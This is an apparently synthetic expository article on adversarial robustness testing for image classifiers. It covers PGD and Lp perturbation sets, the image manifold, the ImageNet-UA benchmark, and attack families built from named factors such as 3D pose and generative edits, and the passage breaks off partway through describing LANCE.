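# Systematic Attack Families for Testing the Robustness of Image Classifiers

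## Adversarial attacks, perturbation sets and the image manifold

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network today, that takes the pixels of an image and returns a label such as "cat" or "stop sign". Its accuracy on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to how it behaves on images altered to make it fail. Researchers therefore also test classifiers with adversarial attacks, which are procedures that search for such alterations. They usually run a hand-picked suite, a short list of attacks chosen by a benchmark's designers. With a systematic attack family, the evaluator instead defines a space of changes (all small shifts in lighting and pose, for example), samples from it, and reports how the classifier performs across the space. The method and its vocabulary draw on research in adversarial robustness, generative modelling and software testing.

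### The attack as a search for high loss

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a classifier gets it wrong although its true label has not changed. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines the term more broadly, as any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it was made from an existing photograph. Most experiments do start from an existing photograph, so the narrower definition is more useful here.

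Write x for the original image, y for its correct label and h for the classifier. The perturbation set S(x) contains all the altered versions of x that the attacker may use. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, describe it informally as the images that count as equivalent to x, and write the attack as an optimisation problem:

maximise ℓ(h(x′), y) over all x′ in S(x)

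The loss ℓ grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The attack succeeds if it finds an x′ that the classifier labels wrongly. The formula doesn't ensure that y is still the correct label for x′, so S(x) must be chosen to include only images for which it is.

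The Lp ball is by far the most common perturbation set. It contains all images x + δ whose difference δ from the original image x has a length of at most ε, where p determines how length is measured. Under L2, length is ordinary Euclidean length, with every pixel value treated as a coordinate. Under L∞, it is the largest change to any single pixel value, so each value can change by up to ε regardless of the others.

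The standard budget for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes, is 8/255 under L∞. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the budget allows a change of up to 8 in either direction, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Each change is small, but the attacker may change all 3,072 values in an image (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). With 17 permitted whole numbers per value, the ball contains roughly 10^3780 images.

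Nobody can try them all, so attacks follow the gradient, which gives for each pixel value the direction in which the loss rises. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows:

1. Start at a random point inside the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel value a fixed small step in the direction that raises the loss.
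4. Pull any value that has left the ball back to its edge (the "projection"), and repeat from step 2.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use ten steps of 2/255 when they train classifiers against the attack. If the random start moves the earlier example's pixel value from 120 to 123 and the gradient points towards a brighter pixel, the value rises to 125, 127 and then 129, and the projection returns it to 128. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. Ten steps of 2 levels are enough to cross the permitted range of 16 levels.

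PGD can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses and no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The result is reassuring but not a proof, and PGD can still fail if a defence makes the model's gradients uninformative. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported.

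Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly everywhere in S(x). An evaluator measures the share that the classifier still labels correctly under the attacks tried, which is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They report one standard network with 94.78% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0% at 8/255. Training on attacked images helps considerably. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives figures for 98 networks trained this way from the public leaderboard RobustBench, which scores them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Their average robust accuracy at 8/255 is 53.44%, and the best reaches 75.28%, with 93.6% on clean images.

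### Attack, perturbation set, family, distribution

Four objects are easy to confuse here, and the meaning of a robustness score depends on which one it refers to. Rotation is a convenient example.

The perturbation set contains all copies of x rotated by at most 15 degrees. An attack is a procedure for picking one image from that set. One attack might try every whole-degree angle from −15 to 15 and return the copy with the highest loss, while another follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the angle. The two attacks may return different images, and a classifier may misclassify only one of them, but both attacks search the same set. AutoAttack similarly combines four attacks that search the same norm ball.

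An attack family is a set of attacks generated by one rule with parameters. For example, the rule might be to warp the image in direction u by at most t, where u is some mixture of rotation, shear and stretching. Each choice of u and t defines a perturbation set and, together with a search procedure, an attack. A probability distribution determines how often each choice of u and t comes up in the test. If the evaluator has several families (warps, lighting changes, weather), the distribution also determines how the test is divided among them.

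*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) defines these objects separately. A function A(x, δ) produces an altered image from an image x and control variables δ. The perturbation set contains every image that A can produce from x with δ inside a ball of radius ε. The score is the classifier's expected accuracy when the test draws an adversary A at random and uses the worst image in that adversary's set. The paper's benchmark, ImageNet-UA, weights eight adversaries equally.

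A classifier's average accuracy over an attack family depends on how the attacks are weighted. Suppose a classifier keeps 90% accuracy against small rotations and 40% against large ones. Its average is 65% if the two are weighted equally and 85% if there are nine small rotations for every large one, even though the classifier and the family are the same. Without a stated distribution, a family therefore has a worst-case score but no average score.

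### The manifold of realistic images

One rule for generating the family starts from how rare realistic images are. Filling in pixel values at random almost always produces static, because realistic images take up a vanishingly small part of the space of all possible pixel values. Yet one can nearly always deform a realistic image slightly and keep it realistic. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross et al., 2024) uses these two observations to motivate the manifold hypothesis, according to which high-dimensional data such as images lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface of much lower dimension than the space around it.

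For example, an image of a handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset has 28 × 28 = 784 grey values. *Morpho-MNIST* (Castro, Tan and colleagues, 2018) describes these digits by a few measurable attributes, namely slant, stroke thickness, stroke length, width and height. Suppose we can vary the slant, thickness and size of one particular 7. Each combination of settings gives a list of 784 numbers, which is a point in a 784-dimensional space, and a small change in a setting moves the point a small distance. Together, the points form a curved surface with three dimensions, called its intrinsic dimension, while the 784 dimensions of the surrounding space are its ambient dimension. Real 7s vary in more ways (some writers cross the stem), so the manifold of all 7s has more than three dimensions, though presumably far fewer than 784.

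At each point, a manifold has a tangent space, a flat space of the same dimension that touches the manifold there as a tabletop touches a ball. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, describe it as the best linear approximation to the manifold near that point. Directions within the tangent space are tangent directions, and directions at right angles to it are normal directions. For the 7, turning the slant knob very slightly lightens the pixels along one side of each stroke and darkens those along the other. That pattern of 784 small changes is a tangent direction. Thickness and size give two more, and combinations of the three make up the tangent space. The remaining 781 dimensions are normal. Adding a grey speck to the blank corner moves the image in a normal direction, since no setting of the knobs produces one.

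Moving along a tangent direction stays on the manifold only to first order. Adding the slant pattern faintly to a 7 makes it lean a little more. Adding it at fifty times the strength leaves a dark ghost on one side of the 7 and erases part of the other, because the manifold curves while the tangent direction is straight. Larger changes must follow the curve to stay on the manifold.

Everyday image changes are harder to sort into on-manifold and off-manifold than the geometry suggests. *DRIFT* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, counts pixelation, aggressive resampling and strong defocus blur as changes with a large normal component, which take a photograph off the manifold. But many people's photographs are out of focus, so a manifold fitted to an ordinary phone album would include some blur, while one fitted to a stock-photo library might not.

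The distinction matters for testing because the manifold has few tangent directions. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural images in a CIFAR-10 class have about 20 dimensions, out of 3,072, using a method based on each image's two nearest neighbours. The method underestimates the dimension when samples are scarce, so the true number may well be higher. With 20 dimensions, a random direction in pixel space has on average about 0.65% of its squared length in the tangent space; with 200, it would have 6.5%. Random noise in an Lp ball therefore hardly tests realistic variation. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, found that on simple character images, gradient-based attacks, though not random, also leave the manifold almost at right angles.

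All of this assumes that images lie on one smooth, low-dimensional surface. The evidence for low-dimensional structure is good. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues note that every study they reviewed put the intrinsic dimension of images orders of magnitude below the number of pixels. The evidence for one smooth surface is weaker. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) proposes a set of separate manifolds with different dimensions. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) summarises the finding behind that proposal, which is that images of the same class seem to occupy a common region, while different classes occupy disconnected ones. If so, there may be no realistic path from a cat to a truck, and a model that imposes a smooth path between them has to fill the gap with images that show no recognisable object.

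### Generators and latent spaces

The machine with three knobs is a simple generator. A generator, or decoder, is a model that turns a short list of numbers z, the latent vector, into an image G(z). The latent space is the space of all possible z. Nobody can write G by hand for photographs, so researchers train a neural network instead. The numbers in z are the trained network's knobs, but they aren't labelled with what they control.

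A generator gives the evaluator a practical way to move along the image manifold. A small change to z moves the image, to first order, along a tangent direction of the generator's surface, and larger changes follow the surface as it curves. The evaluator can find the z that reproduces a given photograph, draw a ball around it in latent space, and take S(x) to be all the images the generator makes from that ball. Wong and Kolter use a variant in which the generator receives the original image along with z. The attack is still a maximisation over S(x), and PGD still applies, but the gradient now runs through the generator to z. A failure found this way is an on-manifold adversarial example. However, the radius of the ball no longer corresponds to a fixed distance in pixels. A step of 0.3 could change a digit's slant almost imperceptibly in one direction and produce a different-looking digit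 in another.

The generator commonly comes from one of three kinds of model. A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks trained together. The encoder maps an image to a narrow probability distribution over latent vectors, and the decoder turns a vector drawn from that distribution back into the image. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and pulls the encoder's distributions towards a standard normal distribution, so that vectors drawn from the standard normal decode into plausible images. The decoder is the generator, and the encoder provides the starting z for any photograph.

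A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The word "adversarial" refers to this competition, not to adversarial attacks. The basic GAN has no encoder, so the evaluator has to search for the latent vector z whose generated image is closest to a given photograph.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it over many steps. If the steps add no further randomness, the starting noise determines the image and serves as the latent vector z. This z has as many coordinates as the image, far more than a few. Latent diffusion models reduce this number by running the same process in the compressed space of an autoencoder. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues argue that diffusion models and some GANs produce better images than VAEs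 because they can properly represent a low-dimensional manifold.

None of these models reproduces the manifold exactly. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues show that even an autoencoder that reconstructs every real image perfectly can turn an unused part of its latent space into images that are off the manifold. The manifold's shape can also be a problem. For example, the surface of a globe is two-dimensional, but it cannot be flattened without tearing or overlapping, so a generator with two latent numbers cannot reproduce it faithfully. If a generator's training photographs contain no snow, no latent vector will produce snow, and a classifier that fails in snow will pass the test.

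### Which changes count

The Lp ball became standard because it is easy to write down, but it matches human judgement poorly. It excludes some changes that any classifier should withstand. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting an image by one pixel. A person would hardly notice, but pixel values along a sharp edge between black and white change by 255 levels, about thirty times the budget of 8. The ball also includes changes that perhaps no classifier should be expected to withstand. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which their best network failed under attack at 8/255, and judged that 727 of the attacked versions no longer clearly showed their labelled class. The judges were three members of the research team and GPT-4, so the exact count is uncertain, but some attacks within the ball do obscure the class.

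Gilmer and colleagues prefer to start from what an attacker can do and wants to achieve. They distinguish attackers who must make an undetectable change, attackers who may change anything as long as the content survives, attackers who need only avoid suspicion, attackers who must deliver some kind of content but can build the image from scratch, and attackers under no constraint. They found no convincing real case of the first kind, which is the closest match to the Lp ball. In the cases they describe, the acceptable change depends on who sees the result. Someone who streams a pirated boxing match past an automatic filter can crop the picture heavily, because viewers will put up with that to see the fight. Someone who wears a disguise to get past a face-recognition camera may also have to avoid making a security guard suspicious.

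When benchmark designers set ε for an Lp ball, they decide which changes a classifier should withstand. With a learned generator, whoever collected the training images makes much of that decision, often unknowingly. An evaluator building an attack family has to decide openly, before drawing the first sample, which changes the classifier should withstand and who gets to choose them.

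## What a hand-picked list of attacks measures

The most thorough attempt to choose those changes by hand is the benchmark ImageNet-UA. Kaufmann and colleagues built it for ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, and published a first version in 2019 and a much larger one in October 2023. It tests classifiers against unforeseen attacks, which are attacks that the builders of a defence did not use in training or tuning. Ad blockers repeatedly face such attacks, because advertisers alter the pixels of their ads to get past blockers trained on the previous generation of ads.

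### Nineteen attacks of one form

The 2023 version has nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. Each takes the form A(x, δ), where the control variables δ must stay within a ball of radius ε. The Snow attack, for example, scatters flakes over the photograph. Here δ sets the brightness of each flake, and PGD adjusts these brightnesses to raise the loss. Because ε limits the controls rather than the pixels, a small δ can still change many pixels by a lot.

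PGD needs a gradient that runs from the loss back through the altered image to δ, so A has to be differentiable. Ordinary JPEG compression is not differentiable because it rounds numbers, so Kaufmann and colleagues had to rewrite it, along with several other familiar corruptions. In one of their comparisons, the gradient search was much stronger than a random search, lowering accuracy to 7.2%, while the random search left it at 74.1% after 1,000 tries per image.

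Eight of the nineteen form the core of the benchmark:

| Attack | What happens to the image | What the search adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Its compressed form changes slightly before decoding | The compressed values |
| Elastic | It warps smoothly | The displacement of each pixel |
| Wood | Concentric rings appear over it, like wood grain | The inputs to the waves that draw the rings |
| Glitch | It turns greyish and splits into horizontal bars with shifted colours | The colour shifts in each bar |
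| Kaleidoscope | Randomly coloured polygons cover parts of it | The fill colours and the lightness of the borders |
| Pixel | Square blocks blur towards their average colour | The degree of pixelation in each block |
| Snow | Snowflakes appear over it | The brightness of each flake |
| Gabor | Patches of striped noise cover parts of it | The values that generate the noise |

The other eleven attacks include fog, blur, a whirlpool distortion and grey prison bars. Developers may tune a defence on these eleven, but not on the core eight.

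### From a distribution to a list

Kaufmann and colleagues define the unforeseen robustness of a classifier h as

E over (x, y) ~ D and A ~ 𝒜 of [ min over x′ in S_A(x) of 1{h(x′) = y} ]

In the expression, the indicator 1{h(x′) = y} is 1 if the classifier labels the altered image correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The minimum is 0 if the classifier mislabels any image in adversary A's perturbation set S_A(x). The expectation E then averages these worst-case results over labelled images drawn from a distribution D and adversaries drawn from a distribution 𝒜.

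Searching for the worst δ makes a large difference to the results. The networks are versions of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained either normally or on attacked images (adversarial training). With random δ, the normal network averages 55.2% accuracy on the eight attacks, compared with 43.2% for a version trained against L2 attacks and 40.6% for one trained against L∞ attacks. When PGD searches for the worst δ, the normal network falls from first to last, averaging 1.6%, while the other two average 13.9% and 10.0%.

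The distribution 𝒜 is harder to supply. It should describe the attackers that a system will meet after release, and nobody knows who they will be. ImageNet-UA replaces it with a list in which each of the eight core attacks has probability 1/8. The resulting metric, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy (UA2), is a plain average:

UA2 = (1/8) × the sum, over the eight attacks A, of h's accuracy against A at distortion level ε_A

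Each attack has a low, a medium and a high level, and the usual UA2 score is for the medium level. Kaufmann and colleagues chose the eight attacks for their diversity and for how well they worked against networks of different sizes. This is a sensible way to build a hard test, but it means that UA2 does not estimate accuracy against a typical attack, because an attack that most networks withstand was less likely to be chosen.

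The 2019 version used a different metric, Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR), which scores a network against one attack at a time. The evaluator averages the network's accuracy over several distortion sizes, divides by the same average for a network trained against that attack, and multiplies by 100. If a defence averages 30% where the specially trained network averages 60%, its UAR is 50. A score near 100 means the defence does about as well as one whose builders knew the attack in advance. Kaufmann and colleagues warned that too narrow a range of distortion sizes can reverse conclusions about which network is more robust. They recommended the largest range at which people can still recognise the images. They also recommended calibrating the range against adversarially trained networks, because an attack that is allowed a large distortion uses all of it only against a strong defence.

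UA2 does not divide a network's accuracy by that of a reference network. It therefore takes less compute, since nobody has to train a reference network for every attack. But the raw accuracies depend on how hard the designers made each attack, and a single attack on which two networks differ widely can determine which one scores higher.

### How much one attack can decide

The headline results of 2023 were low. Adversarial training raised ResNet-50 from 1.6% to 13.9% with L2 attacks and to 10.0% with L∞ attacks, at a cost of about 20 points of accuracy on clean images. The best network was DINOv2, a large vision transformer (ViT) that learned from unlabelled images without any adversarial training. It reached 27.7%. A smaller vision transformer trained against L∞ attacks came close, with 25.8%. The accuracies behind four of these averages, in per cent, are as follows:

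| Attack | DINOv2 ViT-large | ViT-base, L∞-trained (4/255) | ResNet-50, L2-trained (ε = 5) | ResNet-50, L∞-trained (8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 14.3 | 52.6 | 39.7 | 6.9 |
| Elastic | 42.6 | 26.3 | 11.9 | 11.8 |
| Wood | 39.7 | 47.2 | 19.4 | 23.9 |
| Glitch | 17.7 | 13.8 | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| Kaleidoscope | 46.2 | 8.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Pixel | 17.2 | 11.9 | 9.7 | 5.2 |
| Snow | 14.2 | 27.1 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
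| Gabor | 29.9 | 19.5 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| UA2 | 27.7 | 25.8 | 13.9 | 10.0 |

Averaged over ImageNet-UA's eight equally weighted attacks, DINOv2 leads the L∞-trained ViT-base by 1.9 points. Its advantage on Kaleidoscope alone is 38.1 points, which adds 4.8 points to the average. Without Kaleidoscope the order reverses, with DINOv2 averaging 25.1% over the remaining seven attacks and the ViT-base 28.3%. Dropping Elastic instead also reverses the order, but narrowly (25.6% to 25.7%). If the other seven attacks keep equal weights, DINOv2 stays ahead as long as Kaleidoscope makes up more than about 8% of the test, and ImageNet-UA gives it 12.5%. There is no evidence about real attackers that favours either weight.

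It is also odd for the result to depend so much on Kaleidoscope, because much of that attack's effect comes before any optimisation. On a sample of 1,000 images, polygons with random, unoptimised colours already cut the normally trained ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.2% to 6.3%. Random Snow, Pixel and JPEG changes barely affected it. An L∞-trained transformer fell to 10.2% under random polygons, while a small transformer with ordinary training kept 47.7%. Kaleidoscope seems to measure how well a network copes with clutter at least as much as how well it resists an optimising attacker. Both abilities are worth measuring, but the average combines them into one number.

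The comparison between L2 and L∞ training is just as fragile. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline, but its 3.9-point average lead depends entirely on the JPEG attack, where the L2-trained ResNet-50 scores 39.7% and the L∞-trained one 6.9%. Averaged over the other seven attacks, the L∞-trained network is slightly ahead, at 10.4% to 10.2%.

Besides the choice of attacks, a weak search can also cause error. Under L∞ attacks with PGD, DINOv2 kept 16.7% accuracy at a budget of 2/255 and still had 14.4% at 8/255. Such a small drop when the budget quadruples suggests that the search is getting stuck. When Kaufmann and colleagues switched to stronger attacks from AutoAttack, DINOv2 fell to 0.0% at every budget they tried, whereas the L∞-trained ResNet-50 fell only from 38.9% to 33.8% at 4/255. UA2 also uses PGD, so DINOv2's UA2 score of 27.7% may be too high for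 the same reason.

### Later results with the same attacks

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, ran the eight core attacks on CIFAR-10 networks. L∞ training averaged 51.4% and L2 training 49.6%, the opposite order from ImageNet. The L2-trained network again did better on JPEG (64.2% to 54.0%), but it did worse on five of the other attacks. The dataset, network and training budgets all differ from the ImageNet experiment, so the two results can both be right, but they make it hard to recommend one norm in general. The 2023 paper's own CIFAR-10 results are also mixed. L2 training led by 45.8% to 41.5% in one comparison, and the two were level at about 51% when the networks trained on a much larger set of generated images.

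Dai and colleagues also added four attacks to the eight: L2, L∞, a colour shift called ReColor, and StAdv, which warps the image. Average accuracy across all twelve was 44.3% for the L2-trained network and 48.7% for the L∞-trained one. They then measured union accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. In the formula, this moves the choice of adversary inside the minimum. Union accuracy was 0.1% for the L2-trained network and 1.3% for the L∞-trained one. The average suits a system that will face a mixture of attacks, one at a time. An attacker who can try all twelve on the same photograph and keep whichever works would succeed almost every time.

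This test includes two warping attacks, StAdv and Elastic. Elastic is an adaptation of StAdv that smooths the displacements, so that neighbouring pixels move together, and has its own limit on displacement size. The L2-trained network got 45.1% right under Elastic and 0.8% under StAdv. A result listed as "warping: 45%" therefore describes only one setting of a procedure that has many.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used eighteen of the benchmark's attacks as unseen tests for a ResNet-50. They first planted hidden triggers in the network for another part of their study, then fine-tuned it for one pass through clean ImageNet data with different kinds of adversarial training. Most of the versions trained against Lp attacks were less robust to the eighteen attacks than the network had been before. Casper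 and colleagues see no conflict with the 2023 findings, since some of their runs did improve. Still, Lp training helps against unforeseen attacks with full training and the eight core attacks, but it often failed to help with brief fine-tuning and the longer list. It is unclear whether the training or the list made the difference.

### Drawing adversaries from a family

The systematic proposal keeps the formula and changes the source of A. Instead of listing adversaries, the evaluator writes a rule A_θ with parameters θ, chooses a probability distribution P over θ, and measures

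E over (x, y) ~ D and θ ~ P of [ min over x′ in S_θ(x) of 1{h(x′) = y} ]

For warping, θ could comprise the smoothing width and the displacement limit. Elastic and StAdv would then be roughly two points in a plane of possible warps, and the test would draw from the whole plane. Besides the average, the evaluator could report accuracy as a function of θ and see where accuracy collapses between the two points.

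The rule has to specify which parameters the test draws at random and which the attack searches over. In the warping example, the test draws the smoothing width θ, and PGD then finds the worst displacements δ that this width allows. If the attack searched over the width as well, all the sets S_θ(x) would merge into one large set, and the score would be something like union accuracy, possibly close to zero for every network. At the other extreme, if the test also drew the displacements at random, the attack would have nothing to search over, and the score would be average accuracy under random corruption. The ResNet-50 results show that this choice can move a network from first place to last, so the definition of the family has to include it.

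Sampling attacks from a family needn't take more computation than running a fixed list. The core attacks take between 80 and 100 gradient steps each, or about 740 steps per image for all eight. *Position* (2024), a paper arguing for resilience against adversarial examples, attributes the restriction to eight attacks at three strengths to the need for efficient evaluation on ImageNet. But the formula averages over images and adversaries together, so the evaluator can draw a fresh θ for each image and run only that attack. With 50,000 images (the size of ImageNet's validation set) and a true average of 25%, the sampling error is about 0.2 percentage points. This gives a precise average over the whole family with roughly an eighth of the computation. Estimates for small parts of the family will be less precise, because few images will be tested in each part.

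The core eight attacks are public, so they remain unforeseen only as long as developers follow the rule against using them. With a family, the evaluator can draw attacks that no developer has seen in exactly that form. This protects against memorising a list, though a developer who knows how the family is generated can still train on other draws from it. No family covers every kind of attack, since a method for generating warps, for example, will never produce polygons.

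Evaluators still have to choose the distribution P, and a uniform distribution over smoothing widths is no more based on evidence about attackers than equal weights on eight attacks. But P covers a stated range, including the settings between the familiar ones, and others can reweight the results if they expect different attackers.

### What the list does better

Lists remain common partly because their results are easy to reproduce, since the same software can generate the perturbations for any network. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which compares 240 ways of fine-tuning a classifier on six datasets, tests each one with 23 types of perturbation: four AutoAttack attacks under each of three norms, and eleven common corruptions such as blur and snow. UA2 scores are similarly stable. For two ResNet-50 versions, they had a standard deviation of 0.1 points or less across five random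 seeds.

Developers also know what a hand-written attack represents. If a classifier fails under Snow, they know what to look at, and they can judge beforehand whether snow should matter for their application. Kaufmann and colleagues checked their eight attacks with human raters, who correctly identified 91.2% of the attacked images and 95.4% of the clean ones. The raters did worst on Glitch, at 80.2%. This kind of check is manageable for a handful of attacks, but a family contains settings that nobody has looked at.

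The perturbation sets are also exact because the limit on δ determines which images belong to them. Kaufmann and colleagues avoided attacks based on generative models partly because these are often hard to bound and can be unstable. Their attacks run on any image dataset without a separate model, so a poor generator can't cause a failure. They also tuned the step size of each attack separately, from 0.0024 for JPEG to 1 for Pixel. A family of attacks needs suitable settings across its whole range, because the classifier will look more robust than it is wherever the search is badly tuned.

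Most of these advantages come from writing A by hand, and a family of attacks can have them too. Smoothing width and displacement are as easy to understand and bound as anything in the core eight. An evaluator who builds the family from such named quantities loses little except the chance to inspect every attack in advance.

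## Building an attack family from named factors

Smoothing width and displacement describe what software does to an image. An evaluator can also name properties of the scene itself, such as the camera angle, the weather or the colour of a car. Each named property is a factor. The evaluator gives every factor a range or a list of levels, and the family consists of all their combinations. With k factors whose ranges are Θ₁ to Θₖ, the parameter space is the product

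Θ = Θ₁ × Θ₂ × … × Θₖ

and each point θ in it gives one altered image. The evaluator can search this space or sample from it. The image can come from software that transforms a photograph, from a 3D renderer, or from a generative model.

### Geometric and colour transformations

The easiest version starts from an existing photograph. A geometric transformation needs a rotation angle, a horizontal and a vertical shift, and perhaps a scale. For each pixel of the new image, the program finds the corresponding point in the original and blends the pixels nearest to it. A simple colour transformation multiplies every pixel value by a contrast setting and adds a brightness setting. With a contrast of 1.2 and a brightness of −10, a value of 120 becomes 134.

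With only three parameters, an evaluator can search for the worst case without gradients. Combining the 31 whole-degree rotations from −15 to 15 degrees with five horizontal and five vertical shifts gives 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 versions of a photograph. The evaluator can test the classifier on all of them and is certain to find the worst one on that grid.

Small rotations and shifts were already causing classifiers to make errors in the late 2010s, and the problem has persisted. *Which Way Is Up?* (2026), a study of 3D reconstruction, cites earlier evidence that classifiers lose accuracy on rotated photographs and that training on altered copies helps only a little. But rotating a photograph never shows another side of the object, so no rotation of an ordinary bus photograph can reproduce a school bus lying on its roof, an example from *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018).

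### Rendering objects in 3D

A renderer computes a picture from a 3D model, a camera position and a light source, so it can show an object from any side. Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 models of vehicles and street objects and kept the 30 best, one for each of 30 ImageNet classes. They first checked that the renders were good enough. Inception-v3, a standard network of the time, correctly labelled 83.23% of ordinary views of these objects, compared with 77.45% of ImageNet photographs. The main test then went as follows:

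1. Place the object on a plain background in ImageNet's average colour.
2. Draw three rotation angles from the full circle and a position within the camera's view, near or far.
3. Render the scene under bright, medium or dark white light from above.
4. Record the network's label, and repeat.

For the median object, the network was right in 3.09% of samples. Brightness made little difference, as the median gap between an object's best and worst lighting was 2.29 percentage points.

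A second test started from poses that the network had labelled correctly and changed one factor at a time. The figures are medians across objects:

| Factor changed | Share of changes that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the area of the box around the object |
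| Yaw (turning left or right) | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch (tipping forwards or backwards) | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 81% | 9.17° |

The 3.09% accuracy depends heavily on the ranges. The test drew distances evenly from near to far, and the correct answers clustered at the near end, where the object looks larger. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reports a much lower failure rate of 14.5% on random poses for a version of EfficientNet. That network was trained on about 300 million extra images and was the best open-source network in an earlier comparison of 37. The objects and the rendering also differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to better networks.

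Ollikka and colleagues also tested whether people can recognise objects in such poses. Given two possible labels and unlimited time, participants identified 98.9% of the rotated objects, so the poses are a fair test. The best of five vision-only networks scored 70.1%, where guessing gives 50%. About half of the rotated images were ones that EfficientNet had got wrong, which may have made the test harder for networks in general, but the best network still reached only 82% on the other half. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model that takes both text and images, scored 97.7%, close to the human result, while the Claude and GPT-4 models in the same test did much worse on rotated objects than on upright ones.

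The most likely cause is the training data. Alcorn and colleagues took the images that Inception-v3 misclassified most confidently and ran them through two other classifiers trained on ImageNet, which also got over 99% of them wrong. People mostly photograph objects from a few familiar angles. *Every9D-22M* (2026), which introduces a large dataset of objects with known orientations, still finds a strong viewpoint bias in existing datasets. ImageNet3D, for example, consists largely of views from roughly the object's height.

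In 2018, Alcorn and colleagues found that training a network on unusual poses of some objects helped little with new ones. The network's error rate fell from 99.67% to 6.7% on the 30 objects used in training, but only from 99.81% to 89.2% on seven new objects from the same classes. An evaluator who publishes a rendered family should therefore hold back some 3D models as well as some poses, or developers may train a classifier to recognise those particular 3D models. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) argues that solving the problem properly through training would need a very large library of high-quality 3D models, which did not exist at the time.

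*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) groups viewpoints by their distance from familiar reference views and scores segmentation (marking which pixels belong to an object). Scores typically fell as the distance grew, even for recent networks such as DINOv3, but they fell much more for some networks than for others.

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) turned the renderer into a general testing tool. The user collects 3D objects and surroundings, chooses the factors to vary (called controls), and picks a search policy such as a grid. The user then loads a classifier and reads the results by object or by factor. The controls include pose, zoom, background and texture, along with two-dimensional effects applied after rendering.

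The case studies used ResNet-18, a small network with 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet, and objects from 16 classes. Across 20 backgrounds, average accuracy was five times higher in a factory yard than on a grey pier. Some failures occurred only when two factors combined. For example, the network usually recognised an orange at double zoom, but not in one well-lit mountain scene. A test that varied zoom against a single background could easily have missed this.

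Leclerc and colleagues then rebuilt some of the scenes in a real room. For each object, they took five renders the network had labelled correctly and five it had mislabelled, and photographed the real object in the same positions. The network's result on the photograph matched its result on the render 85% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Agreement was weaker for metal objects such as a hammer, whose reflections are hard to simulate.

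### Editing and generating images

A renderer needs a 3D model of every object, whereas a generative model can edit an ordinary photograph. But nobody can tell from the generative model's weights what an edit will change.

How an attack controls an image edit can greatly affect its success. *SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019), an early system, attacked networks that decide whether two photographs show the same person, trying to make one person's photograph match a chosen stranger's. An image editor changed one of 17 attributes, such as hair colour or glasses, and the attack then searched for a blend of the original and edited versions. In its simplest form, the attack adjusted the blend with a single number, so the hair might turn gradually from black to blonde. This succeeded in 0.08% of attempts against one network. When the attack instead blended the editor's internal feature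 maps, with a separate weight for every entry, success rose to 100%.

The attack was still named after the attribute, but almost all of its strength came from a large set of unnamed weights. The goal was hard to reach with the named factor alone, since dyeing someone's hair shouldn't make a network identify them as a specific other person. Even so, a failure under "blonde hair" in such a test is weak evidence that hair colour confuses the network.

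Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, kept closer to the names by making the edits in words:

1. A captioning model describes the photograph.
2. A language model changes one thing in the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the medium (from photograph to painting, say).
3. A filter removes edits that touch the correct label.
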